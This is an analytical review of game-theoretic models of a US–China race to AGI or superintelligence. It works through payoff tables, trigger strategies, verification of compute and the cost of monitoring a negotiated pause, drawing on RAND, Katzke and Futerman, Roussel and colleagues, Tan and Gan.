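It is less obvious which case applies to AI than the phrase "weakest link" suggests. Suppose each racing country builds its own system, each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs each country 20. Although a single reckless developer could then ruin everyone, the second racer adds almost as much expected harm as the first. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 19% with two, so *c*₁ is 2 and *c*₂ is 3.8. The second racer therefore adds 1.8, which is more than *g*, and the game is harmony. With RAND's fixed cost, it would have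 been an assurance game.

The second racer adds less risk if both countries rely on the same flawed safety methods, because their systems would then tend to fail in the same circumstances. It also adds less if only the first AGI matters, as in RAND's model. It could add more risk than the first if racing by both countries led each to cut safety further or brought them closer to war. Abraham and colleagues include great-power conflict among the risks in *c*, and it seems more likely when both countries are racing.

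Unlike RAND's model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the chance of disaster depend only on the more advanced of two firms' systems, so one firm racing alone creates as much risk as two racing side by side. The paper still finds that mutual racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. A firm with a lead can slow to a safe pace and reduce the danger until its rival catches up, which may be worth the lost ground. RAND's two countries start level with each other, so neither can do this. A country with a substantial lead in computing power, as the United States had in 2025, might have that option for a time.

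### Repeated play when AGI ends the game

Governments can revise their policies as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose their pace in each round. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma as long as later rounds remain, but the arrival of AGI ends the game. After each round, the game continues with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *p*, AGI arrives and the countries receive the payoffs above.

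Countries also earn interim returns from incremental progress in rounds without AGI. Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. If a country earns *C* in such a round when both restrain and *F* when it races alone, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*g* − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

If interim returns are zero, this is the same as the earlier condition that *g* must be below *c*. Repetition helps only if restraint brings higher interim returns or if countries can respond to what their rivals have done.

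Abraham and colleagues next consider a grim trigger, under which both countries restrain until one cheats, and then both race until AGI arrives. Leave interim returns at zero. A country that keeps to restraint expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it cheats, it gains the advantage *g* only if AGI arrives in that same round, because its rival races from the next round onwards. It bears the cost *c* whenever AGI arrives, since somebody will be racing by then. Cheating therefore changes its payoff by (1 − *p*)*g* − *c*, and restraint survives when

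(1 − *p*)*g* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*g*.

If *g* is 1.6 and *c* is 1, *p* must exceed 0.375. The one-shot game is still a dilemma, but the threat of a race can now deter defection.

In terms of time, the same condition is that the average number of rounds until AGI arrives, 1/(1 − *p*), must exceed *g*/*c*, which is 1.6. A round is in effect the time a country needs to discover that its rival is racing and to respond. If that takes a year, AGI must be more than 1.6 years away on average. If faster detection cuts this to six months, AGI need only be a little under ten months away on average.

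Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. When firms see each other's progress immediately, and the risk is low enough that a threat to race is credible, a grim trigger can sustain a safe pace if and only if both firms prefer that pace to mutual racing. In RAND's model, *p* approaches 1 as rounds become very short, and the condition becomes that *c* is positive. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when firms can hide their progress for a fixed period, a safe pace survives at intermediate levels of risk only if that period is short enough.

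Their explanation, that a firm racing in secret builds a lead that lasts after its rival responds, exposes a weakness in RAND's model. RAND assumes the odds return to even as soon as both countries are racing, so the head start vanishes. If the cheating country kept half of its advantage, restraint would require *p* to exceed 0.75 rather than 0.375, and AGI would have to be more than four rounds away on average. If it kept all of its advantage, the threat of racing in response would add no reason for restraint beyond those in the one-shot game.

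The threshold also assumes that racing affects who develops AGI first but not when, because Abraham and colleagues fix the chance that it arrives in each round. The relevant *p* is the chance that AGI fails to arrive while one country is cheating. If a secret breakout raised the chance of arrival in that round to 70%, the expected advantage would be 1.12 and cheating would be worthwhile, even if AGI had seemed remote while both countries held back.

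Interim profits can have the same effect. In the basic example, the trigger works when *p* is one half. But if a lone racer also earned 1 in a round without AGI, and all other interim returns were zero, the expected value of cheating would be 1.3 before subtracting the *c* of 1. Since AI products earn money well before AGI, this is a realistic way for the trigger to fail. A known final round would also undermine the trigger, because neither country could punish cheating in that round. Both would therefore expect a race in the final round, which would remove the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

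Repeated play can instead make competition worse, as it does in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### What monitoring and sanctions would have to do

On the assurance side of the boundary, being able to see the other country's choice may be enough for both to restrain. Suppose *c* is 2 and Country 1 verifiably restrains first. Country 2 gets 6 by restraining and 5.6 by racing, so it restrains. Country 1 can foresee this and has no reason to race. When *c* is 1, the same first move fails because Country 2 gets 6.6 by racing, so it races.

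The speed of detection matters even where no one wants to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that can stop developing a technology but cannot restart. When risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because one firm may learn of the other's stop too late to reciprocate. If each firm also has too little trust that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

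Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that even countries with aligned incentives need ways to share information and verify commitments. In every version of their model, a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

In the dilemma, a country that races alone gains *g* − *c*, or 0.6 in the example, so monitoring has to support an expected sanction (the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection) greater than 0.6. That figure leaves out the cost of inspection, which can itself make an agreement unattractive.

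If a country expects to lose 1 for racing alone, its payoff from doing so falls from 6.6 to 5.6 and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Restraint is then the better choice only if the country is at least 80% confident that the other will also restrain itself. An expected sanction on racing of more than 1.6 would make restraint better even against a rival that races, but someone would have to impose it while both countries were racing. Neither country could credibly do that, so this heavier sanction would probably have to come from a third party.

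Resumed racing needs no outside enforcer, but its strength as a punishment depends on how much risk a second racer adds. In the extended model with *c*₁ at 1 and *c*₂ at 2, the trigger works when *p* exceeds about 0.23, a lower threshold than before because mutual racing is a worse punishment. Raising *c*₂ to 3 makes the punishment worse still but turns the game into chicken. A country whose rival races then gets 3.4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so its threat to retaliate is no longer credible. Barrett identified this conflict between severity and credibility in international agreements generally.

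A smaller advantage from coming first would reduce the need for penalties. In the dilemma example, raising the second country's payoff *B* from 2 to 6 lowers *g* to 0.8, below *c*, which is 1. An enforceable promise to share the benefits of AGI could therefore move the countries into an assurance game without penalties for racing. But the promise would need enforcement too, since the country that developed AGI first might no longer need the other's cooperation.

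### Assumptions that could change the game

Both countries in RAND's model have the same payoffs, information and view of the risks. Abraham and colleagues note that real countries may differ on all three, and that there is evidence the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on spreading their use. If so, China would lose less by coming second. Suppose *B* is 6 for China and 2 for the United States, with *c* at 1. China's *g* is then 0.8 and America's is 1.6, so only the United States has a reason to cheat when its rival shows restraint, and only the United States needs to be deterred by a sanction. A difference in capability also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), whose model lets catastrophe outweigh victory, finds cases in which the leader pauses while the laggard races.

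The model also assumes that being first is better, which may be wrong. A second mover can learn from the leader's mistakes, and if this made second place more valuable than first, *g* would be negative and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Minor accidents caused by haste might also provoke a public backlash that slows the country that raced. Abraham and colleagues treat reward and risk as independent, although a more capable AGI could plausibly raise both. In that case, learning that a system is more powerful would not necessarily move the countries towards either a dilemma or an assurance game.

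The model also assumes that governments direct their firms and that only two countries matter. If any one racer imposes the full cost, as the weakest-link assumption holds, then adding countries makes universal restraint less likely. A country that thinks each rival is independently 90% likely to restrain itself is 90% confident of restraint when it has one rival, but only 73% confident that all will restrain themselves when it has three. The payoffs would change with more players, so the 80% threshold from the two-country example would not carry over exactly. Under the weakest-link assumption, though, each additional capable developer is still another party whose restraint the others must be able to verify.

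## Models of a superintelligence moratorium: the case for an assurance game

RAND's model leaves open which side of its boundary the United States and China are on. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that any race worth entering would be on the assurance side. For the sake of argument, they accept two premises of those who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They derive three dangers from these premises.

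The first danger is war. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. It would hold off only if it did not understand the stakes, in which case the United States would have no reason to race; if it could not see the project, which would be hard to hide at that size; or if it expected to win the race itself, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat the great powers' armed forces would also threaten its owner, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to develop controls. The third is concentration of power, since the few people who controlled the system could also dominate their own country's institutions.

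Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. If only one state races, their table lists 0 for the racer and 2 for the restrained state, which would make the game harmony, where restraint pays more whatever the other state does. Swapping those two figures produces the game they describe, and restraint then pays more for a state that is more than one-ninth (11%) confident that the other will also show restraint.

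Another example in the same paper implies that much more trust is needed. In this example, the United States is 90% sure that it can control superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident in China's restraint. If the danger of war raised the total risk of building to 40%, that threshold would fall to 60%. The argument depends on how large the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of losing control.

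### How likely a catastrophe must be

A simple model shows how large the danger must be for a moratorium to be an assurance game. If neither state builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If one builds it and keeps control, that state gets *W* and its rival gets a negative payoff *L*. The builder loses control with probability *d*, in which case both states lose *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system matters.

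A state that builds alone expects (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. This is better than mutual restraint only if

*d* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, they are in an assurance game, because a state whose rival is racing still gains (1 − *d*)(*W* − *L*)/2 by racing too. The table uses *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = 9.

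| Chance of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 12% | −0.2 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Assurance | 81% |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance | 44% |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | −4.5 | −5 | Assurance | 11% |

The threshold does not depend on the value of losing, *L*. Fear of a rival's victory therefore cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although people who favour racing often cite that fear as their main reason. The fear does affect how much each side must trust the other before it will show restraint.

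### Why states may race when restraint is an equilibrium

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each state considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, as the survival-minded states in Katzke and Futerman's example do. *L* is then −9, and the payoffs are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −9 | −5, −5 |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and both states prefer it to mutual racing by a wide margin. But if A thinks B is equally likely to restrain itself or race, restraint gives A an average payoff of −4.5 and racing gives it −3. A will race unless it is more than 80% confident that B will restrain itself.

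Mutual racing is a risk-dominant equilibrium in this game, a term introduced by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. Racing is risk-dominant when P − S, the loss from restraining while the other races, exceeds R − T, the loss from racing while the other restrains. Here the losses are 4 and 1. When *L* was −1, they were 0.8 and 1, so restraint was risk-dominant, and mutual restraint was also better for both players than mutual racing.

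A small doubt about a rival can start a race. If each state thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will race whatever happens, neither can be more than 75% confident that the other will hold back. Both then race, even if both are cautious.

### Verification without enforcement

Katzke and Futerman infer that verification need not be perfect and that a treaty would probably not need enforcement. The example above supports the first claim. Suppose A initially believes there is a 50% chance that B is showing restraint, and sends inspectors who never raise false alarms. A clean report raises A's confidence above 80% if the inspectors would have caught a violation more than three-quarters of the time. A false alarm, however, could start a race that neither side wanted.

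They also expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect than AI in general. It would need very large data centres, and since nobody has built a superintelligence yet, none is part of any country's economy or army. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make inspection harder.

Their claim about enforcement is weaker. In an assurance game, neither side gains by cheating once each is confident that the other will comply, so in that sense no penalty is needed. But in their argument, cheating is unattractive partly because a rival might attack the project. They reject Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, published in *TIME* in 2023, that states must be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and reply that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". A threat of attack is still a sanction, even if no treaty mentions it. If states stopped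 believing in it, racing alone would become more attractive and the game could become a prisoner's dilemma.

Progress on safety could have the same effect. If a pause gave researchers time to cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, the risk would fall below the 10% threshold (with *W* at 1 and *D* at 9), and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would still lose 0.45 if both raced (with *L* at −1), but either could gain 0.5 by racing alone. A successful pause might therefore need more enforcement towards its end than at its start, unless the parties had agreed beforehand on how to resume development together.

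### Whether winning would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, a premise that Katzke and Futerman accept. A decisive advantage may require a long lead, because a rival only slightly behind would have systems nearly as good, and long leads may be hard to keep. Laboratories cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and rivals could copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. A state falling behind could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Even a large lead in software might not produce weapons quickly, since robotics has advanced more slowly.

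The main objection is that AI systems might improve themselves so fast that a small lead would become a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, leaving no government with the advantage. They regard the question as open.

Restraint becomes easier if winning is less decisive. Suppose *W* falls from 1 to 0.5 and *L* rises from −1 to −0.5, while *D* stays at 9. The probability of catastrophe needed for an assurance game drops from 10% to about 5%. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the confidence each state needs that the other will hold back drops from 44% to 22%.

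This consideration may not be enough on its own, even with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They lower P to 1 because of the catastrophic risks of a race, and T to 3 because victory may not be decisive. T then equals R, so a state would have reason to hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise R to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and perhaps deterrence would make mutual restraint safer. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but this last step matters for enforcement because cooperation, which for them includes verification and enforcement, helps to create the assurance game.

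They therefore disagree with Katzke and Futerman about what a treaty would need. Because a breakout might still bring a decisive advantage, they think enforcement "would need to be very strong" and might have to respond to small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

### Unequal rivals and the four worlds

The models so far treat the two states as equals. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, let one be ahead. Each state chooses to race or to pause, and four variables determine the result:

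- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *w*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

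In Roussel and colleagues' model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Cutting safety also makes a racing state faster.

Let *r* be the risk from racing and *q* the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

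*C* > (*w*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *q* − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races if

*C* > ((1 − *r*)*w*/*r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

These conditions produce four possible worlds. In preemption, both states race. The trust world is an assurance game. In harmony, both states pause, and in subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The next table applies the formulas to two equally capable states, so subversion cannot arise in it.

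| *w* | *σ* | *r* | Preemption | Trust | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | *C* below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | *C* below 2.93 | 2.93 to 5.16 | above 5.16 |

A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier to sustain. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 15% probability of catastrophe. At 5%, which Roussel and colleagues give as a typical median forecast for human extinction alone, a catastrophe must be almost twice as harmful before equal rivals give up preemption.

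Two features of the model limit what it shows about a moratorium. First, when both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely, so the pause is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. Second, Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas someone always builds it.

The subversion world differs most from the symmetric games. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, *C* is 2, *w* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and *r* is 15%. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

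| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whether the laggard pauses or races, because it is likely to win anyway and racing adds a risk of catastrophe. The laggard does better by racing, whether or not the leader pauses. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

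Enforcement is therefore needed only against the laggard. An expected sanction of 0.1 would make pausing its better choice whether the leader pauses or races. Inspectors would only have to watch the laggard, although it would probably demand inspections of the leader in return. The leader could not credibly threaten to resume racing, because doing so would hurt the laggard badly but also reduce the leader's own payoff from 0.51 to 0.45. It would need a penalty that does less damage to itself, such as cutting off the laggard's supply of chips. It could also pay the laggard to stop, since the leader gains 0.37 from the laggard's pause and the laggard loses only 0.09. This is a suasion problem of the kind Lisa Martin described.

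### Preemption under a shared danger

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of his reply to RAND, gives the strongest formal case against expecting restraint. An AGI is worth *V* to the first state that deploys it, costs *I* to deploy and stays under control with probability *π*. A catastrophe costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- First to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
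- Second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Being first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. If *π* is 0.8, *V* is 10, *D* is 100 and *I* is 2, the first state to deploy expects −14 and the second expects −20, so each would rather deploy at a loss than let the other deploy first. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the suicide region.

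The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth 0 to each, and if each has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy, then R is 0, T is −14, P is −17 and S is −20. This is an assurance game, and each state needs only 18% confidence that the other will hold back to make holding back its own better choice. The game is an assurance game throughout the suicide region, because deploying first there is worse than 0 but better than coming second. Tan's conclusion follows only if the rival will race in any case, which Tan assumed in replying to RAND.

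The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals can still stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no AGI race between states had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think a state is more likely to race if its rival does.

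A state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If each state puts its own chance of keeping control at 80% and its rival's at 70%, coming second is worth −30 rather than −20. When mutual waiting is possible, the confidence a state needs in order to wait rises from 18% to 36%. Tan predicts that in such cases a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would speed up the race by raising estimates of *D*. That prediction again assumes that the rival will deploy. If both can wait, doubling *D* to 200 lowers the necessary confidence from 36% to 28%.

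Tan is also less optimistic about verification than Katzke and Futerman. Reliable monitoring would calm the race while neither side was close to AGI. But near the end of the race, a laggard could learn from monitoring that its rival was about to deploy, and might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. This is a reason to set a limit well below the point at which either side could deploy.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. In the example, if the second state received 40% of the value of a safe AGI, coming second would be slightly better than coming first, which would remove the reason to pre-empt. He also proposes making the first state liable for a catastrophe, and in the revised paper he puts the necessary liability at twice *D*. Firms could post money in advance, but no court could compel a great power to do so.

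### Perceived payoffs

Governments act on their beliefs about these payoffs, and those beliefs may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has risen since 2023. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government thinks the danger outweighs the value of winning. They also cite the American executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In an essay about the paper, *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues concede that the major powers still seem to expect more benefit than harm from racing.

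Each government also has to judge what the other believes, and public statements are an unreliable guide. Suppose two equal states in the first row of the table of thresholds each put *C* at 2. Both are in the trust world and would pause if the other did. But if each thinks the other puts *C* at 1, each expects the other to race whatever happens, so both race. Inspecting data centres would confirm that the rival was racing, but not that it would prefer for both to stop. Each government would first need to learn how seriously the other takes the danger, for example by testing dangerous systems together and discussing the results.

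## A modelled US–China pause and the price of monitoring it

The models discussed so far mostly leave out the cost of inspection and give little indication of whether a pause could last for years while chips kept improving. In the preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, puts a price on monitoring and asks how long two rivals would keep paying it. He offers the result as a test for Plan A, the programme of joint American and Chinese restraint in the *AI 2040* scenario.

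### The verified pause in Plan A

In AI Futures Project's scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They first halt training, then allow development to resume under joint supervision, with both countries raising a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040 after using the five years to work out how to make more advanced systems safe. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

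The plan assumes that each government will cheat if it can. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), an essay by a blogger who helped write the scenario, describes three safeguards. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres. They would then move the chips to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country could check how they were being used. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop.

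AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that if China hid the other 1.5%, a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

The plan also includes a penalty called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would expect its rival to seize its sites, so it would destroy its own chips first. Gan's model has no such penalty, so a country that catches its rival cheating can only resume racing.

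### Payoffs in Gan's example

Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind. At a review date during a pause, each country either keeps to the pause or secretly advances. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one races alone. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. This report uses R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing, where Gan uses C and R.

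| Outcome for one country | Gan's symbol | Symbol here | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | T | T | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both restrain | C | R | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | P | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It restrains alone | S | S | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

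An agreement can change this outcome. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the rate at which inspectors would uncover a violation, in expected findings per month. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays 27 × *m* in advance and then chooses whether to comply. A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, *w*, the time in which the other country can still act effectively.

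A country that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own programme and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. Restarting is better, so the threat to race is credible.

### Enough monitoring to deter a breakout

If one country cheats while the other complies, inspectors fail to catch it within the window with probability e^(−*mw*). The cheater gets T if it escapes detection and P if inspectors catch it in time. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

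R ≥ e^(−*mw*) × T + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × P.

Rearranging this gives

e^(−*mw*) ≤ (R − P) / (T − P) = 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68.

Inspectors therefore need at least a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. At that probability, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying. A country gains only 0.7 by getting away with a breakout but loses 1.5 if the breakout starts a race, so a fairly small risk of detection is enough to deter it.

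Taking logarithms gives the lower bound on monitoring:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

If the window is 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to uncover a breakout.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also argues that verification need not catch every hidden computation, because states that cheat want to avoid being found out. But this deterrent may give little protection against a government that miscalculates. At Gan's threshold, 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed. Cutting that figure to 10% at the start of the pause would require six times as much monitoring, at a cost to each country of about 5.2, which neither would accept for a gain of 1.5.

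### No more monitoring than cooperation is worth

Each country will accept the agreement only if mutual restraint, after paying for monitoring, is at least as good as a race. This requires 2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0, which gives the upper bound:

*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056.

At the start of the pause, the lower bound of 0.032 is well below this limit. Monitoring at the lower bound reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. But even if monitoring used up both countries' entire gain from cooperation, a breakout would have a 51% chance of success.

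The two bounds also determine the shortest response window that allows an agreement, which Gan calls the critical window. The monitoring needed for deterrence, 0.383 / *w*, stays below the limit only if the response window *w* is at least 6.89 months.

Monitoring that meets both conditions turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual racing is still an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 from racing, before monitoring costs. If it holds back, it gets 1.0 only if inspectors uncover the rival's breakout in time, and 0.6 otherwise, so it races too.

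At Gan's minimum level of monitoring, *m* = 0.032, each country would need to be certain that the other would comply. Cheating and complying are equally good against a rival that complies, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. If *m* were 0.045, a country would comply if it were at least 52% confident that its rival would too, but each country's payoff from cooperation would fall from 1.64 to 1.29. Gan finds that both countries prefer the lowest level of monitoring that can support cooperation, but governments that distrusted each other would have reason to choose a higher one.

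### Why the response window shrinks

Gan measures the follower's response window by how long a secret project would take to catch up with the paused leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas and methods picked up from the leader. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it slows as the follower gets closer because it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

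In Gan's model, a pause freezes both countries' capabilities, but they continue to acquire chips. Computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out of the pause later starts equally far behind but has more computing power, so it needs less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up, in months | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? |
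|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation increased it. By month 24, each would prefer a race, with a payoff of 1.0, to an adequately monitored pause, with a payoff of 0.70.

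Governments that watched only the gap between their best models would miss this change, because the gap stays the same. An inspection standard set at the beginning would also become too slow, because detecting a breakout within ten months is soon enough on the first day of the pause but more than a month too late for a breakout that begins in month 12.

The main cause is the growth in computing power, so a pause that also stopped chips from accumulating would remove it. Plan A's joint control of chip production might make this possible, but the plan calls for building more data centres to speed up safety research. Larsen accepts that this would make AI research faster if the deal collapsed and the data centres survived. He thinks the expansion is worthwhile only if covert projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of the data centres are reliable.

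### What would move the date

The next table shows the last month in which cooperation can be an equilibrium in Gan's model of a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
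| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| The two are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never possible |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

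Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is so close that a breakout no longer has time to succeed. The time the leader spends restarting its programme shortens the window directly, because the follower keeps advancing during the restart. Shared safety research makes mutual restraint safer, which raises the value of cooperating and reduces the temptation to cheat. The research would also need verification, but Gan calculates that it would lengthen the agreement as long as it raised monitoring costs by less than 27%.

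Agreements are harder to sustain between similar rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half the original amount, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months. If the countries were also equal in capability, a breakout would put the cheater ahead immediately. No amount of monitoring could then deter it unless the cheater had to build a substantial lead before the other side lost its ability to respond.

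This is a particular difficulty for Plan A. Its joint ceiling would let the two countries advance together, and its transparency rules would open each country's research to the other. By the time of the five-year pause in 2035, they might be much closer to equal than the leader and follower in Gan's main example, which could make the pause more expensive to monitor. But the prospect of catching up is also part of the deal's appeal to China. As Alexander puts it, China would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour.

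### How much depends on the chosen payoffs

Gan describes his payoffs as illustrative and says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. Small changes to the payoffs can eliminate the agreement. If racing alone were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the monitoring needed at the start would rise to 0.058, just above what the countries would accept. Dates such as month 18.9 are therefore not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. The more general result is that the required monitoring increases as the response window shrinks.

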